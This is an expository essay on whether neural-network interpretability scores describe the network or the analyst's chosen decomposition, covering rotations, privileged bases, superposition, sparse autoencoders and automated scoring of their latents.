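# Whether interpretability belongs to a neural network or to the decomposition an analyst chooses

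## What an interpretability score measures and what the analyst has to choose first

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. A network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Researchers usually begin by splitting these lists into parts and looking for a short description of each part, such as "responds to French text" or "responds to dates". They often summarize the result as an interpretability score, which measures how well the descriptions fit. One such score is the share of parts with a description that predicts when they are active. Papers use these scores to compare methods, and sometimes to call one network more interpretable than another. But an analyst must first choose the parts, which can be the network's own units, other directions in the same space, or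 the entries of a dictionary learned by a second network. The score can change with this choice even though the network stays the same, and researchers disagree about whether it describes the network or the split.

### Two concepts in two dimensions

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, a and b, for each input. The number a is 1 when the text is in French (concept A) and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 when the text mentions a dog (concept B) and 0 otherwise. Concept A lies along (1,0) and concept B along (0,1), so each axis has a one-line description.

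Now turn the axes by 45 degrees. The same point gets new coordinates, a′ = (a + b)/√2 and b′ = (b − a)/√2:

| Input | a | b | a′ | b′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French only | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| dog only | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The first new axis has the same value for a French text as for a text about a dog. The second goes up for dogs and down for French, and is zero both when neither concept is present and when both are. An analyst who wants each axis to follow one concept counts two good axes before the rotation and none after it.

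The rotation loses no information, since a = (a′ − b′)/√2 and b = (a′ + b′)/√2. If R is the rotation and the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, an engineer can rotate h and replace W with WR⁻¹. Because WR⁻¹Rh = Wh, the network's outputs don't change. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the 45-degree case to show that polysemantic responses depend on the coordinate system. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had already made the argument for any invertible linear map.

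The example could describe an analyst rotating the axes on paper without changing the network, or an engineer rotating the weights to produce a second network that computes the same function with different weights. The count drops to zero in both cases, but the second requires the next step to be linear, which is true in only some parts of real networks.

One could also object that "French or a dog" is a good description of the first new axis, because the axis is above zero in exactly those cases. A scoring rule that allows "or" would accept this description. So the count depends on what the analyst accepts as a description, even before the analyst chooses any axes.

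### Neurons, features and superposition

For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per number. A direction is any line through that space. A basis is a set of directions, as many as the space has dimensions, that gives every activation vector exactly one set of coordinates. Rotating the axes of a plane gives another basis for the same plane.

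Transformers, the design behind current language models, contain feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers. Such a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Here, a neuron is one hidden unit of such a layer, read after the nonlinearity. It lies along one axis, so it is a special case of a direction. In the simplest design, the nonlinearity acts on each axis separately, which distinguishes the axes from other directions. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of basis privileged. They give the residual stream, the running sum that carries information between a transformer's layers, as an example of a space without a privileged basis. They hold that asking whether a neuron is interpretable only makes sense in a privileged basis, and that even there neurons are not guaranteed to be interpretable.

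A unit is polysemantic when it responds to several things that seem unrelated, as both rotated axes do. "Feature" is harder to define, but it roughly means a property of the input that the network is supposed to represent. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They had the last one in mind when writing, though they admitted it is slightly circular.

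Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, and features that are rarely active seldom interfere with each other. Shi and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. They store two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both features are 1, which happens with probability p². This readout accounts for 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, whereas a linear readout accounts for at most half. At p = 0.01, the ReLU readout fails on one input in ten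 thousand and accounts for about 99% of the variance.

Rotation and superposition can both produce polysemantic neurons, but they require different remedies. As Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a layer may have no more features than dimensions but represent them in a rotated basis, in which case finding the right rotation is enough. Under superposition, no basis has enough directions for all the features, so the analyst needs more parts than the layer has dimensions.

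### Learning the parts with a second network

The standard way to get such a list is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active entries of a large dictionary. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, an encoder turns the activation vector x into n numbers z, and a decoder turns these back into an approximation x̂:

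$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each of the n entries is a latent. It has an activation rule, which comes from one row of the encoder, and a decoder vector, which is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The word "feature" stays reserved for whatever the network itself represents, since whether latents match features is part of the dispute. Training minimises

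$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activity, and λ sets how much error to trade for less activity. The penalty shrinks all active values towards zero. Training could also lower the penalty merely by making the decoder vectors longer and the activations smaller, so researchers hold the decoder vectors at length one.

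Gao and colleagues' TopK variant drops the penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone. Its encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the analyst chooses the number of active latents per input directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. Two later designs let this number vary between inputs. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

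The loss doesn't depend on the axes, so an SAE gives the same result for the French-and-dog layer before and after the rotation. With two latents and the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ at zero, the dictionary that rebuilds every point exactly with the lowest L1 penalty has one latent along A and one along B, matching the two concepts. A third latent can lower the penalty. When both concepts are present, the two original latents incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single latent along the diagonal rebuilds the same point with a penalty of 1.41. The lowest-penalty dictionary now has a latent for French texts that mention a dog, and the other two fire only for French without a dog and for a dog without French. All three have tidy descriptions, so the number of interpretable latents has risen from two to three even though the layer is the same.

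The number of latents, called the dictionary size, is one of several settings that the analyst picks before training. The others are:

- the layer, and the place within it from which to collect activations;
- the activation function, and with it λ or k;
- the text, its amount, and the length of the passages;
- the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights.

Gao and colleagues used layer 8 of the small language model GPT-2 and a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, with passages of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and up to 16 million latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. An analyst cannot choose the dictionary size by minimizing the loss alone, because an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could give every activation vector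 its own latent and reconstruct it perfectly, a solution Gao and colleagues call "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, and advise trying several sizes on the task at hand.

### From a list of parts to a number

A million latents are too many for people to describe, so language models now write and grade most of the descriptions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents a pipeline whose tests later papers reuse.

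The analyst first picks a site and a decomposition, for instance the residual stream at one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B and an SAE with 131,000 latents, and then a sample of text. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model in passages of 256 tokens and recorded where each latent fired. The sample determines which latents get a score, since those that never fire on it get none. On average, 15% of the latents in that SAE never fired on the web text, compared with 1% on a text collection closer to the one used to train the SAE.

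A language model, the explainer, then reads 40 short snippets in which the latent is active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description. It described one latent as "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", with a further clause about returns and reversals. The description depends on the choice of snippets. Using only those with the strongest activations leads to narrow descriptions that miss the weaker cases, while sampling from the whole range sometimes leads to descriptions too broad to mean much.

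Detection scoring grades the description by giving it to a second model, the scorer, along with a mixture of passages. The scorer predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in each passage. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages with the latent active, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 without. If the scorer correctly classifies 80 of the active passages and 90 of the inactive ones, its accuracy is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85, where guessing would give 0.5. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a different quantity. It takes only the active passages with the strongest activations and reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a random active passage above a random inactive one. *DECODE* (2026), a more recent pipeline, has the explainer write three descriptions per latent from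 20 examples.

Detection scores track human judgement to some extent. When people rated 81 descriptions against passages of text, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.59 with detection scores and 0.69 with scores from fuzzing, a related test in which the scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked.

But each test measures only part of what a unit does. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes Gemma produce words related to reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, close to guessing, because no simple property of the input predicts when it fires. It would score far higher on a test of its effect on the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) likewise examine what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it.

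How the test items are built also matters. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested a rule that only counts the marked tokens in a fuzzing item and is told how many the false items contain. The rule never sees the description, yet it scored 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language-model scorers. This is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the scorers used the shortcut, because their scores stayed at the same level when Chen removed the cues.

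The analyst's last choice is the minimum score at which a latent counts as interpretable. Paulo and colleagues list the scores of eight latents for one sample sentence. With detection scoring, four of the eight pass at a threshold of 0.8, six at 0.7 and all eight at 0.6. With fuzzing, three pass at 0.8, five at 0.7 and five at 0.6.

### The score as a function

All of this fits in one formula. Let N be the network, ℓ the site, and D the decomposition, which splits the activations at ℓ into units u₁ to uₙ. Let X be the sample of text, E the explainer, T the scoring test (scorer and test items included) and τ the threshold. The share of interpretable units is

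$$S(N;\, \ell, D, X, E, T, \tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,T(u_i,\, E(u_i, X)) \ge \tau\,\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if unit uᵢ passes and 0 if it does not. In the two-concept example, turning the axes on paper changes D and nothing else, and S falls from 1 to 0. If the engineer turns the weights instead, D is still "read the axes", N has become a different network with identical outputs, and S falls just the same.

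Nobody denies that S depends on everything in the brackets. van der Ben and colleagues varied the text, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the descriptions, and found that together these changed scores more than the type of SAE did. An analyst can treat such variation as measurement noise and average it out, or at least report it. Differences due to D are harder to treat as noise, because two decompositions can each give perfectly repeatable scores that still differ from each other. So the dispute is over which arguments of S matter, and above all whether N determines what D should be.

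On the first view, the network N singles out one decomposition D, because its neurons are its natural parts. Cammarata argues this for both image and language models in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. On the second view, which underlies the work on superposition, the network has features that need not match its neurons, and D is an estimate of those features that a good enough method will get right. On the third view, nothing in N singles out one D, and an interpretability score describes the network and the decomposition together.

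## The view that a network's own neurons are its natural parts

Researchers who hold this view start from how the network computes. In an MLP layer, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons changes the function. If the architecture already distinguishes the neuron axes from all others, an analyst who reads them is using a decomposition that existed before the analysis.

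### Why rotating the neurons breaks the layer

An MLP layer computes

$$y = W_2\, f(W_1 x)$$

where f is the nonlinearity. Let z = W₁x stand for the numbers that reach the neurons, so that the neurons' activations are f(z). Suppose an engineer wants the neurons to read rotated directions without changing y. Replacing W₁ with RW₁ turns the activations into f(Rz), and replacing W₂ with W₂R⁻¹ should undo the rotation. The output is now W₂R⁻¹f(Rz). For this to equal the old output whatever W₂ is, it must not matter whether the rotation comes before or after the nonlinearity:

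$$f(Rz) = R\,f(z)$$

ReLU fails this condition. In the table, the four inputs of the French-and-dog example are the values reaching two ReLU neurons, and R is the same 45-degree rotation.

| Input | z | ReLU(z) | Rz | ReLU(Rz) | after undoing the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| French only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
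| dog only | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
| both | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (1, 1) |

Three inputs reach the next layer intact, but the French text arrives as half French and half dog. No other second matrix can fix this, because after the rotation and the ReLU, the input with both concepts is exactly twice the French input. Any matrix will therefore give it twice the output.

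Real layers also have offsets, which let the engineer recover all four original outputs by adding 1 to the second rotated number before the ReLU, so that it never falls below zero, and subtracting 1 afterwards. But this works only because none of the four inputs has a negative coordinate, so the original ReLU changed nothing and the layer was linear on them. If the inputs also include negative values on both neurons, the layer's output bends along the lines a = 0 and b = 0, where one of the ReLUs switches on. The rotated layer's output bends along diagonals. Offsets can move the diagonals and a second matrix can change how sharply the output bends, but neither can turn a diagonal bend into a vertical one.

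Two kinds of change do preserve the function. The engineer can reorder the neurons, because the same f applies to each one. With ReLU, the engineer can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights by any positive factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor, for example doubling the first and halving the second. A negative factor fails, since ReLU(−1) is 0 and −ReLU(1) is −1. With a smooth nonlinearity such as softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), even doubling fails. At t = 0, doubling the input leaves the output at 0.69, while doubling the output gives 1.39. Neither reordering nor rescaling changes which inputs activate a neuron, so any description of the neuron still applies.

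Most current language models use a gated MLP, where a neuron's value is the product of two numbers, only one of which passes through the nonlinearity. The network computes this product separately for each neuron, so a general rotation would change the network's output here too. Gating does add one freedom, because flipping the signs of both the linear number and the neuron's outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Which end of the neuron counts as positive is therefore a convention.

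So far this concerns different ways of writing down one network. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, extend the reasoning to two networks that solve the same task. Suppose that an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) converts the first network's values before the nonlinearity into the second's, and that another affine map does the same one layer later. They prove that every neuron the first network uses then matches a neuron of the second, up to rescaling. A ReLU neuron counts as used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its zero point and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. The share of matching neurons is at least

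$$\frac{m}{d}$$

where d is the number of neurons in the first network's layer and m is the smallest number of used neurons with which any network of that design can do the task. If a task needs at least 600 neurons and the layer has 1,000, at least 60% of them match. Yamins and Nayebi sum this up as "hard tasks cause privileged axes".

This result is the best theoretical support I know of for treating neurons as more than a convention of one training run. However, real pairs of networks satisfy the affine condition only roughly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. The bound also weakens when a layer has many more neurons than the task requires.

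### Why the argument fails for the residual stream

The residual stream has no nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately. Attention and MLP blocks read from the stream through one matrix and add their results back through another. Before each read, a normalization step, often RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length. Rotation preserves length, so rotating before or after this step gives the same result. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and normalizes to (0.6, 0.8). The same 45-degree turn as before takes (3, 4) to (4.95, 0.71), which normalizes to (0.99, 0.14). Normalizing first and then turning (0.6, 0.8) also gives (0.99, 0.14).

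Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that an engineer can therefore rotate the whole stream without changing the model's output. They write activation vectors as rows, and the recipe for a rotation Q is

$$W_{\text{embd}} \to W_{\text{embd}}Q, \quad W_{\text{in}} \to Q^\top W_{\text{in}}, \quad W_{\text{out}} \to W_{\text{out}}Q, \quad W_{\text{head}} \to Q^\top W_{\text{head}}$$

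The embedding matrix converts tokens into vectors, and the head matrix converts the final vectors into predictions. Everything written to the stream is rotated by Q, and every matrix that reads from the stream reverses the rotation. All the blocks must use the same Q because the stream is a running sum. LayerNorm, another common normalization step, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which distinguishes the direction (1, 1, …, 1) from the rest, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The *SliceGPT* method first folds this subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which converts a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm one.

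Engineers use this freedom to make models smaller. *SliceGPT* rotates the stream onto the directions in which activations vary most and deletes the others. This removes up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its accuracy on a set of standard tasks. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses a rotation to spread unusually large values over many coordinates, so that four bits are enough to store each number.

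*QuaRot* also shows a practical difference between the residual stream and the activations inside an MLP. It folds its rotation of the residual stream into the weights, so that rotation adds no computation when the model runs. To rotate the MLP activations, it has to compute an extra step after the nonlinearity on every pass. It can fold only the reverse rotation into the next matrix.

An analyst can therefore easily manipulate an interpretability score for single residual stream coordinates by choosing a different Q. The symmetry argument supports interpreting individual MLP neurons, but not individual residual stream coordinates.

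### Why some residual axes stand out anyway

Trained transformers don't quite behave as if the axes of the residual stream were arbitrary. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few of the stream's coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should spread over all d coordinates and contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280.

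They measured the effect with kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features lie along random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a Gaussian, whose kurtosis is 3. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

The outliers remained when Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all rotations alike. To test whether rounding in computer arithmetic was the cause, they rotated the trained model's weights. Its loss changed only a tiny amount, so the finished model did not depend on its axes.

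They then trained two new models with rotations built in. The first used a single random rotation between the residual stream and all the layers. Its stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed. The second used a different rotation for every read and write, and the tails almost vanished. Both models performed as well as the ordinary one, so transformers don't need special residual axes to work well.

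This left Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, as the most likely cause. Adam scales each weight's update using a running average of that weight's recent gradients, so its steps depend on the axes. An extreme version that uses only the latest gradient would keep only the signs of its components. For the gradient (3, 1), it moves along (1, 1). If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (2.83, −1.41) and the step becomes (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves along (3, 1) in the original coordinates either way.

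Later experiments tested this directly. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with SGD plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. They trained the SGD model for about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the difference doesn't come from one model having learned less. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with SGD in GPT-2 models. Their optimizer OrthoAdam, which applies Adam's scaling in a rotated basis, removed the outliers without hurting performance.

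Adam is only part of the explanation. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models with AdamW, a variant of Adam. On their version of the measure, average kurtosis was above 600 with standard normalization layers, but kurtosis peaked below 10 in a redesigned block without those layers, at the same loss. They attribute the extreme outliers to the combination of normalization layers and Adam-like scaling.

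Whether an axis is privileged thus depends on where it is in the network and how the network was trained. The nonlinearity privileges MLP neurons under any optimizer. The architecture gives residual coordinates almost no special status, but training can make them privileged, and an engineer can undo this afterwards with a rotation.

### Cammarata's second look at InceptionV1

In an essay presented as a working hypothesis, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the stronger claim that neurons are also legible. The essay begins with InceptionV1, an image classifier that supplied the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. Cammarata helped establish those examples and now thinks they were misreadings.

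The most famous example is a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects sharp V shapes that open outward. Fox faces, flames and jets of water also activate it, while rounded shapes suppress it. The responses to flames and water are better evidence for this interpretation, because we would not expect them from a neuron that detects cats or cars.

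The other example matters more for superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car signal where it would rarely interfere, and that later neurons could recover it by combining the dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination". *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) explains the new interpretation, in which the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera and feed both the car and the dog circuits. The training images contain far more dogs than cars, so older methods for generating a neuron's ideal image tended to drift towards dogs.

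If the tracing is right, the original example of superposition was misread. Cammarata adds that nobody seems to have published a second circuit of this shape. But one misread circuit doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere, and the same network provides contrary evidence. Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on InceptionV1's early layers and found that some neurons that had looked uninterpretable help represent interpretable features. Those neurons, at least, were easier to interpret in combination than individually.

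### The retrained networks

Cammarata also cites InceptionV1's last layer, where early researchers could interpret almost no neurons. Cammarata trained a modernized network of the same size on the same data and found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技 identifies this network as a ConvNeXt, a later design with residual connections, so it is closer to a new architecture than to a corrected InceptionV1.

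The number of parameters and the data stayed the same, so a simple shortage of capacity cannot explain why the old layer was messy. Cammarata blames the old architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made them look worse than they were. The tools improved between the two counts, so the rise from almost none to almost all overstates the effect of the architecture. But Cammarata also retrained the original design, and its deep layers were still messy.

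If superposition is how networks cope with too few neurons, smaller networks should mix more unrelated things in each neuron. In further experiments, Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that they were broadly legible at every size. Single neurons in the small versions responded to many kinds of car, while the large versions had separate neurons for specific kinds.

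Cammarata also cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. No residual path bypasses this layer, so information has to pass through the ten neurons. All ten were reportedly legible but broader than the original neurons. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

This result fits Cammarata's account well, but it is a weak test of superposition. Superposition works best for rarely active features, and curves appear in almost every photograph, so the hypothesis predicts little mixing in this layer. Squeezing a late layer, which represents many rare and specific objects, would be a harder test.

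### Recursive generalization

Neurons in language models still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and during training comes to detect others, each close to something it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would call the neuron polysemantic.

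Under superposition, a neuron's contents are close to arbitrary because many other packings would work about equally well, so an analyst learns little from finding that two things share a neuron. Under recursive generalization, there is a path between the two, which an analyst can look for in copies of the network saved during training. Cammarata reports seeing neurons grow this way wherever the team looked, including in the least legible neurons of the retrained InceptionV1.

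A patient analyst can connect almost any two things through enough steps. 高 illustrates the idea with a neuron that moves from rapeseed flowers to yellow objects, round objects, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. If we accept chains like this, it is hard to think of a pair that would count against the hypothesis. A stricter test would use an early copy of the network to predict what the neuron will respond to next, or measure how often people find equally good paths between random pairs.

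Recursive generalization also explains polysemantic responses, but it does not remove them. A scorer given a short description and no training history would still have trouble with "iy" and "do it yourself". Cammarata claims that current language models are legible too, with an estimate of roughly 90% for one of them, but advises against relying on any single number. Outside reactions were mixed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who objects that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch.

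### From special axes to readable ones

The symmetry argument identifies the axes on which the network computes, but it gives no reason to expect those axes to be legible, meaning that a person could find a short description of what happens on them.

Neurons can be privileged without representing anything meaningful. In a network with random weights, each neuron responds to a random mixture of its inputs. Yet the neurons are already as privileged as they will ever be, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately and a general rotation of their activations would change the function the network computes. The outlier coordinates of the residual stream, which emerge during training, may be another example. Kaul and colleagues suspect that these coordinates correspond to nothing meaningful in the input, since the same ones are large whatever the text. However, Caples and Neuhaus mention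 early evidence that learned features do align with them.

Training could still align features with neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes how a privileged basis encourages this alignment while superposition pushes features off the neuron axes. Even without much superposition, alignment can be slow. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports experiments on data generated from known variables, which let the researchers check whether each variable ended up on its own axis. The ReLU network soon represented the variables in some linear mixture, but it approached one variable per axis slowly, and the result depended heavily on the starting weights. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made alignment faster and more reliable.

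One response is to change what a description has to capture. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe a neuron mainly by its role in the computation, meaning which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output. They treat similarity among the texts that activate it as secondary. This brings the description closer to the symmetry argument, which is also about computation. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that whether a neuron is called polysemantic can depend on what an analyst counts as one concept.

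But a neuron's role in the computation can be as hard to describe as the set of texts that activate it, so whether neurons are easier to interpret than other directions remains an empirical question. High scores for neurons alone cannot settle it, because a lenient scorer might accept descriptions of any direction. To support the view, neurons must score better than rotated directions from the same layer on the same test.

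## The view that a network has hidden features and the right method recovers them

On this view, a network represents a definite set of features, each with its own direction in activation space. These features would be as much a fact about the network as its weights are, even before anyone found them. Neurons look mixed because the features' directions don't line up with the neuron axes. Low interpretability scores for neurons may therefore mean that the analyst measured the wrong units, rather than that the network is hard to interpret.

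This view answers the rotation argument well. Rotating a residual stream lowers the interpretability scores of its coordinates, but the feature directions rotate with it, so a method that ignores the axes, such as an SAE, can still find those directions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks" with one neuron per feature. If so, an interpretability score would describe that larger network, and the analyst's job would be to recover it.

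### How many directions fit, and what they cost

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their overlap, the cosine of the angle between them, is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. In d dimensions its typical size is 1/√d, and the chance that its size exceeds a tolerance ε is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Among n directions there are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so we expect less than one pair to break the tolerance as long as

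$$n \le e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

With ε = 0.2, about 22,000 directions fit in 1,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 2,000. Doubling the dimensions squares the number.

The overlaps cannot all be zero, though. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, implies that at least one pair among 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions must overlap by about 0.03 or more. Small overlaps also add up. If a later layer computes a feature's value by projecting the activation vector onto that feature's direction, the result also includes a small contribution from every other active feature, called interference. If all 22,000 features had the value 1 at once, the interference would have a typical size of √22 ≈ 4.7, much larger than the feature's own value. If each feature is active on one input in a thousand, only about 22 are active together, and the interference shrinks to √(22/1000) ≈ 0.15.

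A threshold at 0.5 would then mistake an inactive feature for an active one about once in 3,000 cases, which across 22,000 features gives roughly eight false alarms per input. A better readout searches for the sparsest combination of features that explains the vector. Shi and colleagues compare how many dimensions different readouts need to recover any combination of k active features. A single linear map needs a number that grows almost as fast as k², while the sparse search needs only about k log(n/k), if the directions are suitable. An analyst can run such a search, but it is less clear that the next layer of the network can do anything equivalent.

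### What the toy models showed

The geometry shows that superposition is possible, but not that training produces it. Elhage and colleagues tested this on small networks whose features they had chosen themselves. Each feature in the list f was 0 with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezed the list into fewer dimensions and tried to rebuild it:

$$h = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

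Column i of W is the direction of feature i, so the researchers could read the correct directions from W. Training minimized the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When all features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was 0 on 80% of inputs, it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each feature was 0 on 90% of inputs, it stored all five as a regular pentagon.

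The pentagon works because of the ReLU. When one feature is active, its overlap with the two features farthest from it is −0.81, which the ReLU sets to zero without any offset. Its overlap with its two neighbours is 0.31, which a negative offset b can cancel. For example, if the directions have length 1.2 and b is −0.45, the network outputs almost exactly 1 for a feature with the value 1, and 0 for the other four. But it outputs only 0.27 for a feature with the value 0.5, so storing the extra features distorts weak signals. Without the ReLU, the network never does better by storing more features than it has dimensions.

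The change from one arrangement to another was abrupt. Elhage and colleagues also calculated by hand the loss of each arrangement for two features in one dimension, and found a sharp boundary between dropping the less important feature and storing the two in opposite directions.

These experiments are the best evidence that a network can have definite features that its neurons don't show. But the researchers supplied the features and trained the network to preserve them, whereas a language model is trained to predict text. Even in the toy setting, a network short of space sometimes merged two features that always occurred together and stored only their sum, so its features were not the ones that had generated the data. Elhage and colleagues also suspect that the neat shapes are partly peculiar to their setup, and Cammarata disputes the image-model circuit that first suggested superposition.

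### The hope of 2023

In 2023, two groups proposed using SAEs to find such directions in real language models. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents, including some that responded to DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text. A rater who did not know which were latents and which were neurons gave the latents much higher scores. Cunningham and colleagues published a similar method.

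Anthropic's announcement called the latents "features" without reservation and reported that they were largely the same in different models. It described the next main obstacle to interpreting large models as "engineering rather than science". But it also presented dictionary size as a "knob" for choosing a coarser or finer view. This fitted badly with the belief at the time that a layer has a definite set of features, because one setting of the knob should then be right. Researchers soon became more careful. Gemma Scope (2024), which released a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, warned that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

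### When a sparse description is unique

Mathematicians had long studied the underlying problem. Let A be a matrix whose n columns are feature directions in d dimensions, and let each activation vector be x = Aa, where the code a lists the feature values. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero.

Suppose first that the analyst already knows A and only wants the code. The answer depends on the spark of A, which is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero even though the weights are not. Two different k-sparse codes never produce the same x exactly when

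$$\mathrm{spark}(A) > 2k$$

To see why, suppose two different k-sparse codes a and a′ satisfy Aa = Aa′. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, and A maps it to zero, so some set of at most 2k columns of A must be linearly dependent.

Suppose the French-and-dog layer has the columns (1,0) for French, (0,1) for dogs and (1,1) for French texts that mention a dog. Any two are independent, but the first two add up to the third, so the spark is 3. One-sparse codes are therefore unique, but two-sparse codes are not, because the point (1,1) can be written as "French" plus "dog" or as the third column alone.

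In d dimensions, any d + 1 vectors are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1 and k is at most d/2. Almost all matrices reach this limit, but checking a particular one would mean testing an astronomical number of column sets. A quicker test uses only the largest overlap μ between two columns, and guarantees uniqueness when (2k − 1)μ < 1. For the 22,000 directions with overlaps up to 0.2, it guarantees uniqueness only up to two active features at a time. The true limit may be far higher, but this test can't establish uniqueness for the 22 active features in the earlier example.

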